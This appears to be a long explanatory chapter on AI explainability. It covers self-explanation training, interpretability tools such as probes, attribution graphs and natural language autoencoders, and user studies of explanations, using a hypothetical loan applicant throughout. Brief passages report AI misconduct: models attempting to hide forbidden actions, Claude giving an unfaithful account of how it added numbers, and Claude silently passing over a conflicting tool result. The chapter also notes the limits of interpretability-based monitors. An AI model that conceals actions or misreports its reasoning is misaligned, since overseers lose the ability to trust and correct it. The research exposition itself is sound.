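Researchers can also train models to give better explanations, using the results of the counterfactual test as the correct answers for training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answered with and without them. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be.

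| Model that makes the prediction | Exactly right about Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Qwen3-8B's behaviour | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own behaviour | 83.4% |

The second row matters because any capable model could learn some general patterns, such as hints working best on hard questions. Qwen3-8B did much better than a different model with the same training, which suggests that it used information inside itself. Li and colleagues found the same advantage when they trained models to predict the effect of replacing internal activations. Qwen3-8B was exactly right 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%. They also trained models to describe the features of sparse autoencoders. Llama-3.1-8B described its own features better than Qwen3-8B did, and on most measures better than a Llama model with nearly nine times as many parameters.

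One difficulty is that training changes the model. Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it, so the training data contain the explanation "the answer would change to B". After training, the model may answer B in both cases, and the explanation it has learned is out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied such cases. Their training minimised

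−log p(explanation) + λ × (change in the model's answers)

where the second term keeps the model's answers close to the original ones. When the old and new explanations differed, the trained model's explanation sided with its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments of people's stories and 63% for refusals. Without the second term, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

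Guo and colleagues also replaced activations at many places in the model and measured the effect on its answers and its explanations. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the second term. This is evidence that the model's answers and explanations depend on the same internal information, which isn't guaranteed for ordinary self-explanations.

So far the trained models answer only narrow questions about a cue that someone has already chosen. Mara's loan officer, for example, would have to know to ask about her address. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a broader method that rewards a model for mentioning the factors that changed its decision and leaving out those that did not. This training still needs many counterfactual runs to establish which factors changed the decision. Li and colleagues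 advise checking self-descriptions against more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high, partly because people could rely too much on better explanations.

### What the loan officer may infer

Suppose the model adds a reason to Mara's score: "The overdraft in March and her irregular freelance income suggest a risk of missed payments." The officer can check the file for the overdraft. If there wasn't one, the officer has good reason to distrust the score. If there was, the sentence is a useful guess about what would change the score, and the bank's earlier test without the overdraft supports that guess.

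The model's reason leaves out her address, which made a difference of 7 points when the bank edited it, so the officer should infer very little from the omission. If the model had written that it marked her down for her district, the officer should have taken that seriously and tested it. But naming a factor doesn't prove that it mattered. The hint tests count only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so their acknowledgement rates don't show how often models name causes that had no effect.

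Checking written steps can also be useful whether or not they are faithful. If the model writes that Mara earned €2,050, €2,100 and €2,150 in the three months, an average of €2,100, the officer can compare the figures with her statements and redo the sum. If both are correct, so is the average, however the model arrived at it. The officer can't check the score of 54 this way, because the model gives no rule by which an overdraft and an irregular income lead to 54 rather than 60.

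## Reading a language model's internal states

The computation that turned Mara's application into a score of 54 consists of activations. Anyone with the model's weights can record all of them, but working out what they mean is hard. Researchers often practise on addition, where everybody agrees on the right answer and knows at least one good method. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* asked whether GPT-3 had something like the mathematical notion of addition or only something that correlates with it.

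Test scores give a first hint of how GPT-3 does arithmetic. Brown and colleagues found that it solved 100% of two-digit additions and 80.2% of three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of four-digit problems and 9% to 10% of five-digit ones. If GPT-3 had added column by column, with the same independent chance of error in each, 80.2% on three digits would mean about 93% accuracy per column, and it should have solved about 69% of the five-digit problems. It probably used another method, or had trouble lining up the columns because it received long numbers as tokens of uneven length. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and outsiders, who lacked GPT-3's weights, had to look for the answer in other models.

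### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. For example, to detect a carry from the ones to the tens, a researcher runs the model on thousands of sums, records the list of activations h at one layer, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive when there is a carry. If the probe also works on new sums, the activations contain information about the carry. Mirtaheri and Belkin's classifiers, which predicted whether a model would use a hint, worked on the same principle.

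But the model may not have computed the carry. Suppose two entries of h hold the last digits of the two numbers, and the probe adds these entries and subtracts 9.5. For 36 + 59, it gets 6 + 9 − 9.5 = 5.5, which is positive, so it predicts a carry. For 36 + 52, it gets 6 + 2 − 9.5 = −1.5, which is negative, so it predicts no carry. This probe is always right, but it adds the digits itself instead of reading a carry that the model computed.

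Even if the model has computed the carry, it may not use it. For example, one entry of h might hold the sum and another the carry, with the later layers using only the first. A probe could then read the carry perfectly from the second entry, but setting that entry to zero would not change the model's answer.

The same gap would matter in Mara's case, because a probe that predicts applicants' ethnicity from activations shows that the information is available, but not that it affects the score. The Stanford report discusses a mechanism that estimates race from the letters of a name, and argues that evidence that a model has and uses such a mechanism could support a duty to ban the model from loan applications.

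### The logit lens

Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by the *unembedding matrix* W_U, which has one row per token, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities. The *logit lens* applies this final step to an earlier layer:

p_ℓ = softmax( W_U · norm(h_ℓ) )

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. The method requires only the model's weights and no training.

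This invented example uses a residual stream with two entries and a vocabulary of three tokens, and it omits the rescaling. The prompt is "36 + 59 =".

| Token | Row of W_U | Middle layer, h = (0, 1) | Last layer, h = (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 2, 1 | 46.8% | 95.2% |
| 94 | 1, 1 | 46.8% | 4.7% |
| the | 0, −1 | 6.3% | 0.03% |

By the middle layer, the model has ruled out "the" but has not chosen between the two numbers.

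The logit lens can miss information that the model stores in a different format from its output. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) applied probes and the logit lens to a Llama 3 model. The probes could already read the structure of the problem while the logit lens still ranked the correct token low. A later variant, the *J-lens*, measures how small changes at a layer affect later computation, averages this over many positions in many texts, and uses the average to translate the layer's activations. Because some positions add a lot of noise to that average, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations, compute a separate average for each group, and mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. Their version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

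### Changing an activation

Researchers test whether a model uses some information by changing that information inside the model and checking whether the answer changes. In *activation patching*, they copy activations from one run into another. Suppose a model answers 95 to "36 + 59 =" and 90 to "31 + 59 =". If copying one activation from the second run into the first changes the answer from 95 to 90, that activation carried the first number in the sum, and the later layers used it. In *steering*, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations instead.

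*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) used interventions to support an unexpected account of how three mid-sized models add. The models represent a number partly as positions on circles, like the hands of several clocks. On a clock with ten hours, each hour spans 36 degrees, so the number 36 lands on 6, at 216 degrees, and 59 lands on 9, at 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 36 + 59 = 95. Clocks with other periods and a component that grows with the number supply the rest of the answer.

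Interventions can mislead in the same ways as removing parts of an input. The altered activations may be unlike any the model normally produces, and if either of two paths is enough to produce the answer, changing only one may have no effect.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Patching tests one suspected location at a time. An *attribution graph* maps many steps of a computation at once. Anthropic researchers developed the method in 2025, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one:

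1. Train a *transcoder* to imitate the model's feed-forward steps. Like a sparse autoencoder, it represents each input with a few active features, but it predicts what those steps will output instead of reconstructing what went in.
2. Run the prompt through a *replacement model*, in which the transcoder takes the place of the feed-forward steps. Add a correction for whatever the transcoder gets wrong on this prompt, and fix the attention weights at their original values.
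3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, this is the feature's activation multiplied by a constant.
4. Drop the weak connections, group similar features, and name them after the texts that activate them.
5. Change some of the features in the original model to test whether the graph predicts the effect.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, as it answered the prompt "36+59=". The graph showed two main paths working in parallel.

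| Path | What it takes in | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, which Claude would have seen in many explanations written by people, but the graph showed no such procedure. A user who checked Claude's explanation would have found every step correct but would still not know how Claude had calculated the sum.

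The last-digit path resembles a memorised table of digit pairs, but its features were also active in texts that didn't look like sums. In one list of citations, Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which first appeared in 1960. The answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the features for "6 plus 9" were active. This is the kind of reuse hoped for in the Stanford report, and it is better evidence of a general mechanism than any number of correct sums. It doesn't show how Claude adds five-digit numbers, or how GPT-3 did.

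The graphs gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so a graph can't show why the model moved information from one word to another. When the correction for the transcoder's errors is large, the graph leaves much of the computation unexplained.

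### Automatic descriptions of neurons

Naming the features in a graph by hand takes too long when there are millions of them. OpenAI tried to automate the job in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 received passages marked with the activations of one neuron in GPT-2 and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only this description to guess the neuron's activations on other text. The description's score was the correlation between the guessed and real activations.

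In an invented example, a neuron responds to vehicles, but GPT-4 first describes it as responding to railways.

| Word | Real activation | Guess from "railways" | Guess from "vehicles" |
|---|---|---|---|
| train | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| bus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| station | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| sea | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.32 | 0.95 |

Both descriptions explain the strongest activation, so someone who looked only at "train" couldn't choose between them.

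OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2, then scored each description by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. About 1,000 descriptions (0.3%) scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. A low score can mean that the description is bad, that GPT-4 predicted badly from a good description, or that the neuron responds to several unrelated things. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, so the low scores were not due to the neurons alone.

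*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the same descriptions more strictly. If a neuron represents a concept, it should respond to all texts that refer to the concept and to no others, and changing the neuron should change how the model handles the concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or no effect of the kind the descriptions implied.

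For several years, researchers mostly blamed superposition for making neurons hard to interpret and turned to sparse autoencoders instead, but some returned to neurons in 2026. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A neuron can take positive and negative values, and each direction counts as a pole. In his commentary *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the work important but warns against reading it as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the two figures measure different things.

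Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and effects generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a builder with plenty of labels may still do better with a probe. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

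### Asking a model about another model's activations

Newer methods have a language model describe a whole activation instead of individual neurons or features. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) put activations from one model into the prompt of another, in place of ordinary tokens, followed by a question such as whether the text the first model read is a film review. The second model, the *activation oracle*, is usually a copy of the first. It learns from questions whose answers the researchers already know.

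An activation oracle's answers sound equally sure whether or not it has read anything useful from the activation. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) quotes Karvonen and colleagues' warning that their oracle often answers "even when confidence is low". *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that further training can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts, so a "no" doesn't prove that the concept is absent. The question can also suggest the answer, so an oracle asked whether a loan applicant seems foreign might guess from the question alone.

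A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) works without questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The *verbaliser* receives an activation h and writes a description z of a few paragraphs. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

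‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. In effect, this is a sparse autoencoder with English text in place of the list of features. The researchers measure success by the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction 1. On three Claude models, the NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one test, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to run code. The researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the NLA's descriptions, Claude had already worked out 491 before it used the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the features for the tool's 492 did.

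The researchers could also edit a description and turn it back into an activation. In one example, Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting activations to Claude's own. Claude then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked only about half the time.

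### How often the descriptions are wrong

A high reconstruction score is no evidence that a description is true, because training rewards any description that lets the reconstructor recover the activation. To get readable text at all, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbaliser on another Claude model's summaries of the preceding text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced summaries like these with implausible statements. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

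Normal NLAs also invent details. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than names and quotations, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They could check only claims about the text. The error rate for claims such as that the model "suspects a test" is unknown, because there is nothing to check them against.

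*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how well these systems distinguish a true account of a conversation from a false one. The true account always scored better than an account of a different conversation. But when the false account was fluent and changed only one, two or four claims, the true one scored better in just 56% to 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Changing a claim moved the reconstruction error by only 0.06 degrees, compared with nearly 24 degrees for an account of another conversation.

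Researchers disagree about whether more training makes false claims more common. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. The two groups used different models and measures, so both results may be right. The second group slowed the growth of unsupported details in three families of open models by rewarding descriptions for distinguishing between whole ranges of possible activations instead of recovering a single one.

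Even so, NLAs can reveal information that is hard to get by asking the model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had Qwen3-8B guess the age group of bloggers, the period of old books and the native language of people writing in English. Qwen3-8B guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself with almost all of the 32 ways of asking. A model that scores loan applications may likewise represent an applicant's native language without mentioning it, though the descriptions would not show whether this lowered the score.

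### What builders and laboratories can do

All of these methods need access to the model's activations, so a builder who uses GPT-6 through an API can't apply any of them. With an open-weight model, a probe or the logit lens takes little computing power. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished NLAs for several open models, and anyone can try some of them on a public website. But describing every activation with an NLA takes a lot of computing power. For a loan application of 5,000 tokens, an NLA that writes up to 500 tokens per activation could produce 2.5 million tokens for a single layer. Attribution graphs also require a transcoder trained for that particular model.

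Suppose Mara's vendor switches to an open-weight model and wants to know whether the model penalises foreign names. The vendor could use an NLA to look for signs that the model represents the applicant's origin, then train a probe on applications with known origins to confirm it. Next, it could remove the probe's direction from the activations and score the applications again. If the scores changed, but didn't change when the vendor removed random directions of the same size, that would be evidence that the model uses the applicant's origin. Editing the name on the application is a simpler test and works through an API, so reading the activations helps most when nobody knows which edit to try.

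Companies can do all of this on their own models, even when they keep the weights private. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They confirmed the cause by finding examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. The descriptions alone could not have confirmed it.

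This kind of practical work has displaced the search for complete explanations. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it can measure progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms and now favours research likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the written reasoning of newer models may reveal less, as with GPT-6 Astra. Another is that Anthropic needs to find the causes of specific incidents, such as its models' attempts to hide forbidden actions.

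Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text is making progress. Anthropic already bases some of its product monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

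## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

A faithful explanation is of little use to Mara's loan officer unless it leads to better decisions. Deletion and pointing-game tests can't show whether it does, because nobody in them uses the explanation to make a decision. Researchers run experiments in which some people see a model's answer with an explanation and others see the answer alone. The researchers measure how well people predict the model's answers, how well people catch its errors, and whether people and the model make better decisions together. An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others.

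### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne and colleagues used language models to predict how other models would answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to an altered question, first without its explanation and then with it. With the explanation, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Over 700 questions, the accuracy gain amounts to about 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be chance.

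Language models doing the same task gained far more from the explanations than the volunteers did, about 15 points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. The models and the volunteers made the same prediction only about 60% of the time. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured may therefore not carry over to people.

The volunteers did best when the explanation stated a rule that also covered the new question. Other explanations distracted them. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to show how a plausible detail can mislead someone who would otherwise have predicted the model's answer correctly.

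### Catching wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | People agreed when Theta was right | People agreed when Theta was wrong | People's overall accuracy |
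|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with right and wrong answers alike. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. (Even without any support, people preferred the wrong answers, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

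The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The experiment therefore tested plausible explanations, the kind chatbots write by default, and can't show how people would respond to explanations known to be faithful.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Because only three questions had contradictory explanations, some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

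The length of an explanation also affects people's confidence in the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people estimated the probability that a language model's answer was right. The researchers measured how often a person gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People who read the models' normal explanations scored about 0.6, while the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78.

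Long explanations made people more confident than short ones did, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that may be due to chance.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people could better judge whether a model's answers were correct when the wording matched the model's own probability, so that "I am not sure" accompanied a low probability. Their result comes from selecting the cases in their data where the wording and probability happened to match. However, people's own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. Developers can match the wording to the probability only if the model returns its probabilities.

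Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could not easily check a model's answers. Each of the 125 participants, all high-school graduates, judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1 to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

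| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures support a weaker claim. People who saw the chain of thought accepted many more right answers without accepting more wrong ones, and they made just as many correct judgments overall. With 25 people per group, the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is only about seven judgments. Showing arguments for and against is promising for users who most want to avoid accepting a wrong answer, but it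 needs a larger test.

### Deciding together with the model

An explanation can improve people's decisions and still leave them worse than the model's. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone spotted 51.1%, people with an AI's help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed this pattern in many studies that had reported benefits from explanations. They argued that the goal should be for a person and an AI together to do better than either alone.

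The experiment had 1,626 participants and used tasks at which people and AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were favourable, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, an American law-school admission test. For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. People who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI were right 88% of the time.

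Explanations brought no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence in any of the three tasks, even when an expert had written them. In most cases they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The exception was book reviews, where most people could spot the AI's errors without help, and this may have taught them to distrust it.

Whether such an explanation improves decisions overall depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 yes-or-no recommendations, so rejecting a wrong one gives the right decision. Without explanations, the officer follows 70% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, those rates rise to 80% and 70%.

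| | Right decisions if 80 recommendations are right | Right decisions if 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 66 | 60 |
| With explanations | 70 | 55 |
| Always following the model | 80 | 50 |

The explanations make the officer worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones, but they raise the officer's accuracy when the model is usually right. Any persuasive explanation will therefore look helpful in a study where all the advice is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy and states that all of the AI's advice in the test was correct.

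A newer experiment with LSAT questions found a large benefit from explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw a language model's explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 60% for the model alone. When the model was wrong, the people who saw its explanations found the right answer 47.5% of the time, more often than any other group. People who saw explanations by human experts answered 55.5% of the questions correctly.

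The reported statistics are consistent with groups of only about 20 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The result is still evidence that explanations can help people correct a model's errors. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. But this can't fully explain the benefit, because Bansal and colleagues used the same kind of question and found none.

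### Doctors and medical images

The best evidence from professionals comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 American radiologists received 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw either just GPT-4's diagnosis, its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

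Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis and reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). But GPT-4's diagnoses were also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning (80% correct instead of 75%), so some of the benefit may have come from the better diagnoses.

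Spitzer and colleagues checked this by keeping only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. On those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, but the effect of the reasoning was not significant. In another analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, radiologists still did better with the reasoning. The reasoning probably helped, but by less than the headline figure.

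When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed the diagnosis about 30% of the time, much the same as those who saw only a diagnosis. Radiologists given a list of five possible diagnoses followed the wrong first suggestion 80% of the time. The list seems to have led them to settle on one diagnosis too early, which is what doctors use such lists to avoid.

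These explanations were text. There is much less evidence about how doctors use heatmaps and concept scores from CLIP-type models. *SkinCLIP-VL* (2026) describes a skin-cancer system built on a frozen CLIP encoder. Twenty dermatologists reviewed 50 difficult cases and gave its outputs average scores of 5.2 out of 7 for trust and 5.3 for justification, higher than they gave two other systems. The dermatologists found the outputs convincing, but the scores don't show whether the outputs would improve their diagnoses.

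Evidence about how explanations affect decisions comes mainly from other image models. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Heatmaps and other attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on concepts or on similar example images were associated with both better decisions and better opinions. The reviewers call this evidence methodologically fragile. They excluded 90 other articles because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

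### Why user ratings are misleading

People can like an explanation because it makes an answer seem right. When Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how well Theta justified its answers, explanations without sources scored 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask one if they saw no explanation, compared with 27.6% if they saw one.

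In the exam experiment, people rated the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83.0% of the time, more often than any other kind of explanation. But a different model had written these arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so they could not be a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer. People rated the chain of thought as helpful only 56.5% of the time, though an unconvincing one sometimes helped them notice a wrong answer. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and made 66.7% of their judgments correctly, compared with 86.7% and 55.8% when they found it helpful.

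People can also rate a system as more useful even when it doesn't improve their decisions. In Bansal and colleagues' study, 70% of participants working with beer reviews found the AI useful when it showed expert-written explanations that included a counterargument whenever the AI was unsure, compared with 57% when it showed just its confidence. The explanations did not make people significantly more accurate.

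Explanations that satisfy people without informing them are a particular problem for language models, because developers train the models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Palod and colleagues suspect that this training makes explanations more satisfying but no more informative. A company could make the same mistake if it chooses between explanation methods by customer satisfaction.

### What the successful cases have in common

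When explanations helped, readers could usually check them for contradictions or against other evidence. The Brazil explanation gave population figures that contradicted its own claim, so readers could find the error with simple arithmetic. The radiologists could compare GPT-4's reasoning with the scan. In the exam experiment, where people had little to check the answers against, explanations raised the share of correct judgments by at most 6.6 percentage points.

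The same is true of researchers who used explanations to find spurious cues. Someone who sees a heatmap highlight the logo on a garbage truck knows that the logo isn't part of the truck, and can paste it onto other trucks to see whether the model's prediction changes. The team that found the asthma rule in the pneumonia model could ask how hospitals treated asthma patients. These cases are not controlled experiments, and a report of one success doesn't show how many other explanations didn't help.

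Sources help for the same reason, but only if people read them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong but gave sources, people who clicked on one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Across all the answers with sources, people also spent longer on a question when they clicked, 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), other experiments have found that citations can increase trust even when they support an answer poorly.

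People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking the answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking AI answers about a document: the document itself, passages retrieved from it, and an explanation by a language model. People accepted more answers and trusted the AI more when they had the explanation. For answers that combined information from several places, people with the full document were the most accurate, although the differences may have been due to chance.

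*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly found that, in a fact-checking experiment with 208 crowd workers, people who reported relying more on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less tended to use the underlying evidence. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may prefer to look things up.

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), doctors in kidney medicine and obstetrics used a system that let them inspect the evidence behind a prediction. This made them more confident in their diagnoses and allowed them to catch the system's errors. They lost trust when an explanation made no medical sense, for instance when the system treated a value of zero as a risk. Losing trust is useful if the prediction is wrong, but it could also lead a doctor to reject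 a correct one.

A reason that links to the overdraft in Mara's bank statement would therefore help her loan officer more than a longer, more fluent paragraph. If the overdraft belonged to another customer, the officer could see the mistake at once. But the link would not reveal a reason the explanation left out, such as Mara's address.
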